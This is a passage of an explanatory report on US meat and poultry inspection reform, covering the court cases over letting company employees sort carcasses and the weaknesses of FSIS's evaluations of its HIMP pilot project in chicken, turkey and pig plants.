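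An infection can be confined to a lymph node and leave no visible mark. How much this matters for people who eat pork is less clear. If such infections are now very rare in American herds, as Esteban's remark implies, inspectors could have been cutting into millions of healthy pigs to find a handful of cases, possibly spreading *Salmonella* in the process. For pigs, the scientific case for looking instead of cutting seems stronger than the case against it, although the waiver study would have made this easier to judge.

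The critics have a stronger case on faeces. Visible faecal matter is direct evidence that gut contents have reached the meat, and cutting it away removes the bacteria it holds. In the pilot plants, generic *E. coli* fell along with the faecal scores. The fall can't all be credited to better trimming, because some of those plants had also added antimicrobial rinses or new equipment, and the two sets of measurements were about two years apart. Still, inspectors who can't detect *Salmonella* on a clean bird can spot faeces on a dirty one if they have time to look. At poultry line speeds, they may have only a second or two per bird.

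The science is also a poor argument for company sorting. A company employee cannot see *Salmonella* any better than a federal inspector can, so handing the search for visible defects to companies does not by itself protect people from bacteria. The Academy argued for moving effort to controls and tests that deal with bacteria directly, and changing who looks at the carcass achieves that only if those controls and tests come with it. In *Comments of Consumers Union to the U.S. Department of Agriculture* (Hansen, 2018), a senior scientist at Consumer Reports' policy division urged USDA to withdraw its plan for company sorting of pigs because of the evidence then available.

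For pigs, the tests became weaker as the companies' role grew. According to the Consumer Federation of America (2026), the 2019 rule abolished the *Salmonella* performance standards for whole pig carcasses and let each plant choose its own microbiological tests. The group also complained that FSIS had never meaningfully defined "process control", which those tests were supposed to demonstrate. It argued that inspectors would therefore face pressure to approve a plant's controls whatever the tests found.

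## What the courts said about delegating inspection

Congress told USDA to examine carcasses, and the agency cannot stop just because it thinks inspectors would be more useful elsewhere, even if the examinations do little to protect people from bacteria. Section 604 of title 21 of the US Code, part of the meat act, requires the Secretary of Agriculture to have "inspectors appointed for that purpose" carry out a "post-mortem examination and inspection of the carcasses and parts thereof" of all livestock slaughtered for food. Section 455(b), part of the poultry act, requires "post mortem inspection of the carcass of each bird processed". The poultry act also requires inspectors to be federal or state employees. Neither act defines "inspection", and the lawsuits over company sorting were mostly about what the word means.

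### Watching is not inspecting

In the first version of the pilot project, government inspectors did not examine every carcass. Company employees sorted the carcasses while inspectors watched them and checked random samples of what they had passed. FSIS planned to hand over the work in stages, starting with defects that a worker could trim off and ending with every task involved in controlling slaughter. It would treat meat as fit to eat because it had judged the plant's systems sound. Three plants began in September 1999. That month, a district judge ruled for USDA, reasoning that "inspection" did not clearly mean examination by sight, touch or smell.

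The inspectors and their union appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. USDA did not deny that for about 90 years everyone had taken inspection to mean examining the carcass with the senses. It argued that a federal employee also inspects a carcass by watching a plant employee examine it, and that its staff would see every carcass go past in any case.

Judge Randolph replied in June 2000 that one might as well call umpires pitchers because they watch others throw baseballs. He wrote that every inspection involves observing something, but a foreman can observe widgets on an assembly line without inspecting any of them. The acts required close attention, a "critical appraisal", and a government inspector's decision on whether each product was adulterated. If federal employees in the pilot were systematically inspecting anything, he wrote, they were "inspecting people not carcasses".

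Randolph did this without giving any weight to USDA's view. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, a court first asked whether Congress had clearly settled the question. The court went on to a second step only if the statute was silent or ambiguous, and there it had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency. USDA argued that an undefined word left it room to interpret. Randolph answered that an undefined word has its ordinary meaning, and he stopped at the first step.

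The charge of unlawful delegation succeeded only against sorting. The plaintiffs had not asked the court to strike down HACCP plans, and Randolph described the 1996 rule without suggesting it was flawed.

### One inspector back on each line

USDA redesigned the pilot within three months. In the 11 poultry plants, a "carcass inspector" would stand near the end of each line and examine every bird after company employees had sorted, washed and trimmed it and before it was chilled. In the three pig plants, inspectors at up to three points would examine the head, the internal organs and the carcass. A second kind of inspector would move around the plant, checking samples and company records.

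The union said this was still not inspection. It submitted statements that inspectors stood four feet from the line, and sometimes as many as ten, while up to 215 chickens a minute went past. It also complained that inspectors never saw the birds' urinary systems. USDA disputed much of this. District Judge Lamberth, who approved the redesign in January 2001, decided he did not need to settle the dispute. In his view, the distance, the speed and the choice of organs were technical matters for the agency. He pointed out that the appeals court had called "inspection" unambiguous without defining it, and he found the word "absolutely ambiguous" about how thorough an inspection must be. Under *Chevron*, USDA's answer therefore only had to be reasonable.

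Lamberth also had to interpret Randolph's statement that delegating the inspection of carcasses to plant employees violated the acts. He read it as barring government inspectors from merely watching, not as barring companies from examining carcasses first. Otherwise, he wrote, an employee who saw a carcass crawling with maggots would have to leave it on the line and hope that the government inspector noticed. This is a good argument for letting companies remove obviously bad carcasses, but a weaker one for his reading of Randolph's sentence, which he had to rewrite in a footnote to make it fit. The union, AFGE, complained that he was openly disagreeing with the appeals court, and appealed again.

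The union lost in *American Federation of Gov. Employees v. Veneman* (2002), where Randolph again wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. He treated the case as a new question because federal inspectors were now examining carcasses, and the court had to decide whether they were doing it properly. A statute can be clear on one question and unclear on another, he wrote, using the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is much less clear whether it covers roller skates. The court held that the redesigned pilot complied with both acts because federal inspectors examined every carcass that left the line. Nothing in the meat act stopped plant employees from removing some bad carcasses first.

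The two rulings require a federal decision on every carcass that a company wants to sell, but they do not require any particular amount of time or attention for it. Three inspectors on a traditional poultry line might share 90 birds a minute, which gives each inspector two seconds per bird. The permanent system that USDA adopted in 2014 has one inspector at the end of a line that can run at 140 birds a minute, or about 0.43 seconds per bird. It is hard to see how anyone could give a bird the "critical appraisal" of Randolph's first opinion in that time, although supporters of the system would say that the inspector has less to find because sorting has already removed most of the bad birds.

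The redesign was only an experiment, and Randolph warned that the ruling "may not necessarily foreshadow" what a court would decide about a permanent rule, since by then there would be evidence on how well the system worked. AFGE's *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now* emphasized this warning. The union's president, Bobby Harnage, said USDA might have won the battle but not the war.

### Supreme Beef and the *Salmonella* standard

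In his first opinion, Randolph summarised the 1996 rule as giving companies complete control over production, "subject only to the performance standards set by FSIS". Between the two union rulings, another appeals court removed the main penalty for missing one of those standards.

Supreme Beef Processors ground beef it bought from other companies. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), 47 percent of the samples in FSIS's first set of tests contained *Salmonella*, against a limit of 7.5 percent. In the second set, 20.8 percent did, although the company said its own parallel samples had barely met the standard. Five weeks into the third set, FSIS told the company it was failing again. Supreme Beef promised to comply within 180 days but did not explain how, and FSIS decided to suspend inspection. The company sued on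 the day the inspectors were due to leave, and a district judge ordered them to stay.

USDA can refuse to pass meat only if it is adulterated. Under one of the meat act's definitions, meat is adulterated if it contains a harmful substance, but a substance that was not added counts only if there is enough of it to make the meat "ordinarily" injurious to health. *Salmonella* did not qualify, because ordinary cooking kills it, so raw beef containing it was legal to sell. The D.C. Circuit had said so in 1974, adding that American "housewives and cooks normally are not ignorant or stupid", and USDA did not contest the point.

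USDA relied instead on a definition that covers meat prepared, packed or held in insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health". It argued that a high *Salmonella* rate was a sign that a plant lacked proper controls against bacteria in general. The court read "rendered" to mean that something must happen in the plant to make the meat worse, so bacteria that arrive with the raw material do not count. Supreme Beef had said all along that it failed because its suppliers' trimmings carried a lot of *Salmonella*, and USDA never denied this. The agency argued that a grinder should buy cleaner meat or control what it bought.

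A hypothetical example shows why the court thought the test measured the wrong thing. Suppose one grinder buys trimmings of which 30 percent carry *Salmonella*, and treats them so well that only 15 percent of its ground beef does. Another buys trimmings at 2 percent and handles them so carelessly that its beef reaches 7 percent. The first plant fails the standard and the second passes, although only the second made the meat worse. FSIS tested the ground beef but not the incoming trimmings, so its results could not show whether the plant had caused the contamination.

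USDA replied that grinding spreads *Salmonella* from contaminated meat to clean meat inside the plant. The court held that this could not make the meat injurious, because the law did not regard *Salmonella* in meat as injurious. That follows from the definitions, but the premise about cooking does not seem to match what happens in kitchens. In a later risk assessment for poultry, FSIS assumed that *Salmonella* from chicken and turkey made about 175,000 Americans ill every year.

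The ruling was narrower than Supreme Beef wanted. The company had argued that USDA could never use *Salmonella* tests to judge conditions in a plant, which the court called an oversimplification. The court held the standard invalid "because it regulates the procurement of raw materials". A limit on the increase in *Salmonella* between incoming and outgoing meat might have avoided the court's first objection, though probably not its point about cooking. FSIS could still take samples and treat a bad result as a reason to look for faults in the plant's controls. But it could no longer close a plant just because it had failed three sets of tests. It had to show that something in the plant was insanitary, which meant going back to judging procedures and records.

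After the decision, companies could still design their own controls, but the government had lost the automatic penalty that was supposed to hold them to measured results. The decision therefore supports the critics' complaint about weak enforcement more than their complaint about delegation. The weak enforcement came more from the wording of the meat act than from any reluctance at FSIS.

Supreme Beef was in liquidation by the time the court ruled. The court let the National Meat Association, a trade group, join the case so that the issue could still be decided if the company ceased to exist.

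### Consumers who could not sue

When USDA made company sorting permanent for poultry in 2014, as the optional New Poultry Inspection System (NPIS), the advocacy group Food & Water Watch sued almost immediately. It raised the questions that Randolph had left open, such as whether employees could lawfully condemn birds and whether every carcass would get a real inspection. No judge answered them, because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

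In the D.C. Circuit's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. Vilsack* (2015), Food & Water Watch claimed a higher risk of food poisoning as its injury. Judge Wilkins wrote that the plaintiffs had to plausibly show that NPIS substantially increased this risk and that they then had a substantial probability of falling ill. They did not plausibly show the increase, although they submitted sworn statements from government inspectors, one of whom said that some birds with food safety defects were probably reaching the public. They also cited 14 pilot plants where 208 of 229 noncompliance records concerned visible faeces that company employees had missed.

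Wilkins accepted that the inspectors' statements might be alarming, but none of this evidence compared the new system as a whole with the old one. NPIS moved some inspectors off the line to check hygiene and take samples for bacteria, and the plaintiffs alleged nothing about how much good that would do. The 208 records had the same defect, since nobody had said how much faeces got through in traditional plants. FSIS had predicted in its risk assessment that under most scenarios illness would fall or stay the same. The plaintiffs failed even the lenient test that applies at the start of a case, which suggests how little the testimony could prove about overall safety, but Wilkins did not find that NPIS was safe.

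The plaintiffs also said they would have to spend more on chicken from farmers' markets, and Wilkins held that people cannot create standing by spending money because of a fear. Judge Henderson agreed that they should lose, but she thought they had no injury because they could buy chicken at farmers' markets and had not shown that it was scarce or unreasonably expensive.

The inspectors' union also lost. It argued that Congress had already decided that adulterated poultry harms consumers, so any breach of the poultry act must injure them. The D.C. Circuit rejected this in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Vilsack* (2016), a short unpublished judgment, because a plaintiff needs a concrete injury even when an agency has broken a statute. The union had won its 2000 case in the same court, and Randolph's opinion in that case did not discuss standing.

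A company in Supreme Beef's position can easily establish standing, because a regulation that can close its plant injures it. Consumers must prove a statistical risk before a judge will consider whether the regulation is lawful. The rules on standing therefore made it much easier to challenge FSIS for being too strict than for being too lenient.

### How the pig cases ended

NSIS, the 2019 system for pigs, did get a ruling on the merits. Food & Water Watch, the Center for Food Safety and others sued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, where two former USDA veterinarians stated that the new system would expose consumers to more contaminated pork. USDA replied that NSIS pork was no riskier than any other. In *Center for Food Safety v. Perdue*, decided in September 2022, the judge held that whether NSIS pork was riskier was part of the merits, so he had to assume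 the plaintiffs were right about it when deciding whether they could sue. This test was much easier to meet than the one Wilkins had applied.

The plaintiffs then lost on every point. The judge found it lawful to leave the lymph nodes to company sorters, because section 604 does not mention lymph nodes or palpation, and it was enough that federal inspectors looked at every head, carcass and set of organs. FSIS therefore took little legal risk in 2026 when it stopped requiring anyone to cut the nodes. The plaintiffs also objected that NSIS halved the number of inspectors on the line and allowed faster lines, leaving each inspector less time per pig. The judge answered that section 604 contains no speed limit and that government veterinarians could slow a line if necessary. Another federal court had already struck down the removal of speed limits in 2021, but on grounds of worker safety.

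The ruling went further than *Veneman* on live animals. The meat act also requires federal inspectors to examine pigs before slaughter. Under NSIS, employees can remove and dispose of dead, dying or otherwise unfit pigs before an inspector sees them. The judge accepted this because the company never offers those pigs for slaughter. The reading is sensible, since nobody will eat them, but it means inspectors may not learn how many sick animals arrived or what was wrong with them.

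The plaintiffs also attacked the evidence for the rule, pointing out, for example, that FSIS had revised its risk assessment after public comment had closed. The revised version still predicted about 2,500 fewer *Salmonella* illnesses a year, but the range now ran from 1,719 more to 6,685 fewer. The law on agency rulemaking requires only that an agency give reasons for its conclusions, and the judge found that FSIS had done so. USDA's victory is therefore weak evidence that the rule made pork safer.

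Three animal welfare groups, Farm Sanctuary, Animal Equality and Animal Outlook, brought a separate case in New York. The district court found that they had standing to sue but ruled for USDA on the merits. On April 16, 2026, the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, ruled that the groups lacked standing because none of them had shown that the rule was likely to harm it (Konnath, *2nd Circ. Says Animal Groups Can't Challenge Swine Rule*, 2026). Daily Intake's *2nd Circuit Finds Animal Groups Lack Standing to Challenge Swine Rule* (2026) reported that the groups had argued the rule would force them to divert resources.

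### Glickman after Chevron

In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, even when it is ambiguous. Under *Skidmore* deference, which is older and weaker, they may still give weight to an agency's experience if its reasoning is persuasive.

*Glickman* should easily survive the end of deference to agencies' readings of statutes, because Randolph found the acts clear and did not defer to USDA. If anything, the decision is now more secure, because USDA can no longer hope that another appeals court will find "inspection" ambiguous and defer to the agency's reading. The same is true of *Supreme Beef*, which the Fifth Circuit also decided on the text alone.

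The rulings in USDA's favour relied more on deference, but not all of them depended on *Chevron*. Lamberth's approval of the redesign did. On appeal, Randolph gave USDA's view only *Skidmore* weight, which courts may still give, because the agency had changed the pilot without making a formal rule. The California judge relied first on the text of section 604 and used *Chevron* as a fallback. *Loper Bright* also left standing as precedents earlier decisions that had depended on *Chevron*.

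A court would now take a different approach to the question that *Veneman* left to the agency. A new plaintiff could argue that the best reading of "inspection" includes enough time for a critical appraisal, and that 0.43 seconds is not enough. A judge could no longer reply that USDA's view only had to be reasonable. But the acts don't indicate how many seconds an inspection should take, and a judge might well conclude that Congress meant to leave such details to the Secretary.

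The New York case could have tested this. Animal Outlook's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiffs-Appellants* (2025) and the reply from USDA (2025) both came after *Chevron* was overruled, but the Second Circuit ruled on standing and so did not have to decide what the meat act requires.

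## What the pilot project in slaughter plants measured

The judges who ruled on company sorting mostly avoided deciding whether it made meat more or less safe. The pilot project, the HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project (HIMP), was supposed to find out. FSIS was announcing "spectacular results" by July 2000, when it had complete data from seven plants. But HIMP was a weak experiment, and its data support a more modest conclusion than either FSIS or its critics drew.

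### Before and after in volunteer plants

FSIS could not force plants to take part, so it asked for volunteers. It wanted only plants that slaughtered young animals, which have fewer diseases than older ones and account for about 90 percent of slaughter. Sixteen chicken plants, five pig plants and five turkey plants signed up at first, but no cattle plants did. Managers generally told GAO that more control over the line would help them improve safety and raise productivity.

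The Research Triangle Institute (RTI), a nonprofit research organisation, took the measurements under contract. According to FSIS's *HACCP-Based-Inspection Models Project*, the agency's web page on the pilot, RTI first took a baseline in each plant while government inspectors still did the sorting. Over five weeks, its staff examined about 2,000 randomly chosen bird or pig carcasses per plant that had already passed inspection, and counted the defects inspectors had missed. Over six weeks, it also tested 300 samples per plant for *Salmonella* and generic *E. coli*. Company employees then took over the sorting, and RTI repeated the measurements after a transition period. It had to collect this second set again when the court-ordered redesign put a government inspector back on each line. FSIS would count the new system as a success only if it did at least as well as the old one.

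For chickens, FSIS turned the baseline into seven standards. Two covered safety defects, namely signs of infection throughout the body (septicaemia and toxaemia) and visible faeces. The other five covered what FSIS regarded as quality defects, such as bruises and feathers. For each of these five standards, the agency ranked the 16 plants from best to worst and set the limit at the 12th plant's result. At the plant ranked 12th for feathers and oil glands, 80 percent of carcasses had them, so a pilot plant passed if no more than 80 percent of its carcasses did.

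Thomas Billy, who then ran FSIS, called these standards tougher than what traditional inspection achieved. They were tougher for the four plants that ranked below the limit, but the other 12 already met it, and most of those could have become somewhat worse without failing. FSIS told GAO that it chose 12th place so that most participants could meet the standards. It was stricter about safety and set the limits for infection and faeces at zero, partly because its regulations already prohibited visible faeces. The 12th plant had infection on 0.05 percent of carcasses and faeces on 1.5 percent.

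### The first 11 chicken plants

Five of the chicken plants, two of the pig plants and all the turkey plants dropped out after their baseline measurements. Some managers blamed uncertainty about the pilot's future after the court ruling. The pig data were incomplete when GAO reviewed the pilot in 2001, so GAO analysed only the 11 chicken plants that RTI had measured under both systems. The table shows how many met each limit after the change, and how many did better or worse than in their own baseline.

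| Measure | Limit (share of carcasses) | Plants that met it | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection throughout the body | 0 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Visible faeces | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Other animal diseases | 1.7% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Bruises, sores and similar defects | 52.5% | 11 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ingesta (partly digested feed) | 18.6% | 9 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Feathers and oil glands | 80.0% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
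| Pieces of the digestive tract | 20.8% | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| *Salmonella* | 20% (existing rule) | 9 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Generic *E. coli* | No pilot limit | – | 2 | 9 | 0 |

No plant met all seven of the pilot's standards. Three met six of them, and one met only two. The plants did poorly on the standard for faeces, but most had also failed it under traditional inspection, and a limit of zero is very hard to meet when someone examines 2,000 birds. A plant with faeces on one carcass in 1,000 would have about an 86 percent chance of failing, even though its contamination rate would be one-fifteenth that of the 12th plant in the baseline.

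The changes from the baseline are more informative. Faecal contamination improved at four plants and worsened at none. *Salmonella* results worsened at five plants and improved at two, although the seasons may explain this. Quality mostly declined. FSIS replied that feathers and similar defects do not make people ill and that workers can usually remove them later. That argument is less convincing for ingesta, which comes from the digestive tract. In its standards for pigs, FSIS put ingesta in the same safety category as faeces and set the limit at zero.

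Hargis and colleagues, whose review for FSIS defended the pilot, looked at much the same data and were far more positive. They relied mainly on averages. Besides the sharp fall in faeces, the average rate of infection across the 11 plants fell 18-fold, while the three quality defects that increased rose by only 10 to 44 percent. They argued that the large improvements mattered more than these increases, especially because the improvements concerned safety.

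Both ways of counting are legitimate. Infection was so rare in the baseline, at perhaps one or two carcasses in 2,000, that a single plant could have eliminated it without producing a statistically significant change, which is probably why GAO counted ten plants as unchanged. But an average can hide one bad plant, which matters because each plant would be responsible for its own sorting.

FSIS's inspectors also checked carcasses in the pilot plants as part of their normal work, and the plants did much better in those checks than in RTI's. FSIS found that seven of ten plants met six of the seven standards. All ten met the limit for feathers, whereas RTI found that only three of 11 did. FSIS's samples were larger and covered a longer period, but the agency acknowledged to GAO that such a wide gap needed investigation.

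The gap matters because FSIS used its inspectors' figures to promote the pilot. In June 2001 it announced that safety defects had fallen by 99.9 percent compared with traditional inspection, but RTI's staff had measured the baseline, so the two figures came from different observers. Billy had made another doubtful comparison in August 2000, when he said that the rate of faecal contamination had fallen from 1.5 percent under traditional inspection to an average of 0.2 percent in seven pilot plants. He was comparing the pilot plants' average with the result of the 12th-best baseline plant, and three-quarters of the baseline plants had done at least that well.

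### The missing control group

Most of the managers told GAO that they had made other changes to the line after the baseline. They had added brushes, water washes and antimicrobial rinses, and some had modified the machines that remove the organs. Any of these changes could have made carcasses cleaner, regardless of who sorted them. FSIS did not record which plants made which changes, so nobody could separate the effects.

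A control group would have helped, and FSIS passed up two chances to have one. It could have taken a second set of measurements at the five chicken plants that dropped out, since RTI already had their baselines. Managers at two of those plants, both large, had offered to run half of their lines under each system. FSIS refused because it thought two inspection systems in one plant would be too hard to maintain, and both plants left the pilot. FSIS also thought it would be unfair to keep any volunteer out of the new system.

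FSIS defended the pilot by saying it had compared two whole systems, not two groups of sorters. Hargis and colleagues agreed. They argued that a HACCP plant is supposed to keep adjusting its process, so the new rinses were part of what the pilot was testing. They accepted that a side-by-side trial with split flocks would have produced valuable data that the pilot could not. But they thought that withholding a useful rinse from the traditional line would be hard to justify, and that adding it to both lines would spoil the control.

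Adding the rinse to both lines would have been the right control for the question of who should sort the birds, because sorting would then have been the main difference between the lines. The change in who sorted the birds was also the only one that FSIS required of the plants. Even a comparison of whole systems needs to show what would have happened without the pilot. About 175 other chicken plants could have installed the same rinses and brushes while keeping traditional inspection, and HACCP was still new to all of them. If they improved as much as the pilot plants, the pilot produced no additional improvement.

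The choice of plants was another problem. The pilot included only 11 of the country's 186 chicken plants, in seven of the 35 states that produced chickens, and none of the 11 was very small. GAO estimated that FSIS would have needed 125 randomly chosen plants to generalise to the whole industry. A sample that large is needed to estimate a percentage to within five points, but a smaller random sample could have revealed a large difference between the systems. Hargis and colleagues replied that chicken plants are much alike and that the pilot's states produced most of the country's chicken.

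Their reply does not address the possibility that better plants were more likely to volunteer, and FSIS's early figures suggest that they were. In July 2000 Billy reported that 5.5 percent of samples from the first seven pilot plants had *Salmonella*, against 10.3 percent nationally, and said this demonstrated that FSIS's strategy was working. But an FSIS fact sheet put the rate at the same plants under traditional inspection at 6.1 percent, so most of their advantage over the rest of the industry existed before company employees began sorting birds.

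### Why noncompliance records increased

Inspectors wrote more noncompliance records for faeces after the chicken plants joined the pilot. FSIS attributed the increase, which seemed to confirm that the birds had become dirtier, to more frequent checks. Under traditional inspection, inspectors took ten birds off each line twice a shift and checked them closely. In the pilot they did this eight times a shift, so they checked 80 of the roughly 43,000 birds on each line instead of 20.

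The extra checks would produce more failure records even if nothing in the plant changed. Suppose 1.5 percent of carcasses have visible faeces, the rate at the 12th plant in the baseline. An inspector who checks 20 birds per shift has about a 26 percent chance of finding at least one dirty bird (1 − 0.985²⁰). With 80 birds, the chance rises to about 70 percent. An inspector who writes one record for every shift with a failure would therefore write 2.7 times as many records. One who writes a separate record for every dirty bird would write four times as many, since the average number found per shift rises from 0.3 to 1.2.

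Checking four times as many birds cannot by itself increase the records more than fourfold, however dirty the plant is. GAO found that they increased more than twentyfold at one plant. The extra checks could explain that only if inspectors there had been checking about four birds per shift before the pilot, instead of the required 20. FSIS said that staff shortages had sometimes prevented inspectors from finishing the old checks, but it is hard to believe that they had skipped four out of five.

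So either the birds had become dirtier or inspectors had previously seen faeces without recording them. RTI's results count somewhat against the first explanation, because RTI found no plant where faecal contamination had become significantly worse. But its staff spent only about five weeks examining carcasses under each system, while the records covered up to a year, so contamination at the plant could have been worse when RTI was not there. Inspectors in the pilot also had more time to write records, as some of them told GAO in its survey.

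The same calculation supports FSIS at some other plants, where the number of records less than doubled even though there were four times as many checks. The birds at those plants had probably become cleaner, unless inspectors were putting several failures into one record, which they often did.

One plant received 469 faecal records in ten months, or about 11 a week. At one plant, more than 90 percent of the faecal records described repeats of earlier failures. FSIS notified plants of repeated problems in only two instances and let every plant stay in the pilot. It told GAO it was still considering how many repeats should lead to further action. FSIS should have specified what would count as failing before it tested whether companies could be trusted with sorting.

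### Twenty pilot plants and 64 others

A decade later, FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP)* (2011) did use a comparison group. It compared the 20 chicken plants then in the pilot with 64 traditional plants of similar size, line speed and location, mostly using data from 2006 to 2010. It found that the pilot plants had visible faeces about half as often, a lower rate of health-related violations, and a *Salmonella* rate that averaged about 80 percent of the rate in the traditional plants. FSIS concluded that a system based on the pilot would be at least as safe as the existing one.

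This design was better than the first because FSIS compared rates of violation and not just the number of records, which avoids much of the problem with counting. But the pilot plants were still volunteers, and matching plants by size and location does not make them equally well managed. The pilot plants were also still unusual. Lange (2007), in *Public Health Lessons from HACCP-Based Inspection Models Project*, an FSIS presentation, counted 20 pilot plants among 224 chicken plants, and 18 of the 20 were large.

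The *Salmonella* comparison was the weakest part of the evaluation. GAO found in 2013 that FSIS had used results from its routine testing programme, which was not designed to compare the two groups. FSIS could not say how many plants the figures covered in any year. The pilot plants had a significantly lower *Salmonella* rate from 2006 to 2008 but not in 2009 or 2010.

In 2010 FSIS also took far fewer samples from the comparison plants than from the pilot plants. A full set of tests took 51 samples, one for each day of production. FSIS had 427 samples from the 64 comparison plants, enough for about eight full sets, and 1,390 from the 20 pilot plants, enough for 27. It chose plants for testing partly by their past results, to concentrate on those with the most *Salmonella*. If the few comparison plants it tested were the worst of the 64, the pilot plants would look better than they really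 were. The smaller samples in 2009 and 2010 also made it harder to detect a real difference, so the results for those years do not show that the groups were equal.

FSIS also cited the amount of checking as evidence of safety. Its inspectors performed an average of 14,136 checks away from the line at each pilot plant in 2010, compared with 8,724 at the others. This shows that FSIS moved some of its effort from sorting to verification, which was one of the pilot's purposes. But FSIS needed the results of the checks, not just their number, to show that the chicken was safer.

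The evaluation reflects less well on the government inspector who remained on each line. According to FSIS, fewer than 800 carcasses per million had faeces on them when they reached this inspector, who detected nine per million. If the true number was near 800, the inspector caught about one in 90. FSIS took the low numbers as evidence that company sorters were doing their job and that one inspector per line was enough. Critics pointed to the difference in rates between the two kinds of inspector, but FSIS officials told GAO that the rates were not directly comparable because the inspectors had different roles. That is partly fair, since an inspector who takes a bird off the line can examine it much more closely. But it also suggests that the quick look the courts had required for every bird found very little of the faeces present.

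### GAO's second review and USDA's reply

By 2013 FSIS had proposed a permanent system for chickens and turkeys that resembled the pilot, and GAO examined whether the evidence supported it. FSIS had promised a thorough evaluation when it announced the pilot, but its main test of the plants against the pilot's own standards used data from only two periods of about two years each, one at the start of the pilot and one around 2009 to 2011. Inspectors had recorded the data for most other years on paper forms, which were still in the plants, and FSIS said compiling them would take too much work. GAO objected that data from two periods could not show how the plants had performed over time. FSIS had separately reviewed data from July 2003 to the end of 2004, which filled a small part of the gap.

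FSIS never published an evaluation of the turkey pilot. It said that five plants were too few to provide much information, but it relied partly on its experience with them when it proposed the new system for turkeys. It also argued that turkeys and chickens go through similar processes. GAO pointed out that the standards differed, with feathers and similar defects allowed on 95.9 percent of turkeys and 80 percent of chickens. The tests for bacteria differed too, since inspectors rinsed a whole chicken but wiped parts of a turkey with a sponge. USDA replied that its risk assessment had used *Salmonella* data from 65 turkey plants. Nearly all of those plants must have been outside the pilot, so the data could help show whether more government checks went with less *Salmonella*, but they provided little evidence about company sorting.

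The cost estimate had an even narrower basis. FSIS took the results of a 2001 survey of 12 chicken plants in the pilot and applied them to all 335 chicken and turkey plants in the country. It had no cost data from turkey plants, and it did not tell the public about these limitations in its proposal.

GAO nevertheless supported concentrating inspection on the greatest risks. It made only two recommendations, that USDA disclose the limitations of its evidence on poultry and collect the data needed to judge the pig pilot. USDA accepted both but disputed GAO's account of the pilot's purpose. GAO had quoted the original aim, which was to use inspectors more effectively, but Under Secretary Elisabeth Hagen wrote that the agency's thinking had since shifted towards public health. GAO replied that officials could not provide any document defining the pilot's purpose other than the public notices.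 The dispute matters because each aim needs different data. To judge efficiency, FSIS needed to know what happened to the inspectors taken off the slaughter floor. The first 14 chicken and pig plants had 202 inspectors there instead of 259, but in 2001 USDA had given GAO no evidence that it was using the other 57 elsewhere in the food chain.

Alfred Almanza, the administrator of USDA's FSIS, also replied in public, complaining about press coverage that seemed to discredit the proposal. In *Full Disclosure*, he argued that the proposal was mainly about safety and would prevent at least 5,000 more illnesses a year. Government Executive's news report on the dispute, *USDA*, listed his other figures for the pilot plants: faeces appeared about half as often, the *Salmonella* rate was 20 percent lower, and inspectors checked for faeces four times as often.

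These were largely the results that GAO had just questioned, and Almanza did not address its objections to the *Salmonella* data. The forecast of 5,000 illnesses was also less certain than "at least" suggests, because FSIS's proposal had given a range of 1,540 to 10,547. That range came from a model of what would happen if inspectors did more unscheduled checks away from the line. GAO could not verify the model because FSIS had not explained many of its assumptions.

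Almanza also said that GAO had failed to mention that independent experts had found the study's approach to food safety valid. He meant Hargis and colleagues, but GAO had added their conclusion to its final report, in a footnote, after USDA complained about a draft. Almanza did not mention that the same experts had found no evidence that the pilot reduced *Salmonella*. FSIS later cited the pilot in *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014), the rule that created NPIS.

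In January 2002, responding to GAO's first report, FSIS agreed that it should require formal training for the company employees who sorted carcasses. At the time, managers in the pilot reported giving these employees anywhere from 4 to 80 hours of classroom training. But the 2012 proposal left training to the companies. FSIS thought they had enough incentive to do it well because inspectors could stop or slow the line. GAO interviewed 11 groups that knew the pilot, including the main chicken, turkey and meat trade associations, and all of them named the lack of required or standardised training as a weakness.

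### Five pig plants

In 2013, USDA's Inspector General also criticised FSIS for failing to assess whether the pig pilot made food safer. FSIS's *Evaluation of HACCP Inspection Models Project (HIMP) for Market Hogs* (2014) compared the five pig plants in the pilot with 21 similar traditional plants.

Company sorters removed 3.0 pigs per 1,000, while government inspectors in the traditional plants condemned 2.7. This is some evidence against the fear that companies would keep unfit animals on the line to make money, although the totals do not show whether the sorters removed the right animals.

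The violation rates are harder to interpret. From 2006 to 2010, health-related violations were 1.2 times as common per check in the pilot plants as in the traditional plants. In 2012 and 2013, they were 1.1 times as common in the traditional plants. FSIS had switched to a new records system in 2011 and used a different list of health-related regulations for the later figures. The pilot plants may have improved, or the reversal may reflect a change in what was counted.

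*Salmonella* was on 0.69 percent of samples from the pilot plants and 1.35 percent of those from the 21 similar plants. This difference was far from statistically significant, which FSIS said was probably because the sample was small. FSIS also compared the pilot plants with all 147 traditional plants in a national survey. The rate in those plants was 3.05 percent, and this difference was highly significant. But the 21 similar plants, which did not use company sorting, were also well below the national rate, so most of that gap probably comes from the kind of plant. FSIS could not use its regular testing programme to investigate further because it had stopped testing pig carcasses for *Salmonella* under that programme in July 2011.

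The clearest advantage for the pilot plants was in drug and chemical residues. In 2012 and 2013, 0.15 percent of their samples had illegal levels, compared with 0.76 percent at the other plants. Residues come mainly from what farmers give their pigs, and sorters cannot see them, so company sorting probably did not cause the difference. The pilot plants may have bought from more careful farms.

FSIS concluded that the five plants were performing as well as comparable ones and saw no reason to end the pilot. The data are consistent with that conclusion, but with so few plants, they are also consistent with company sorting being somewhat better or somewhat worse than government sorting.

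## The permanent inspection systems and the dispute over line speed

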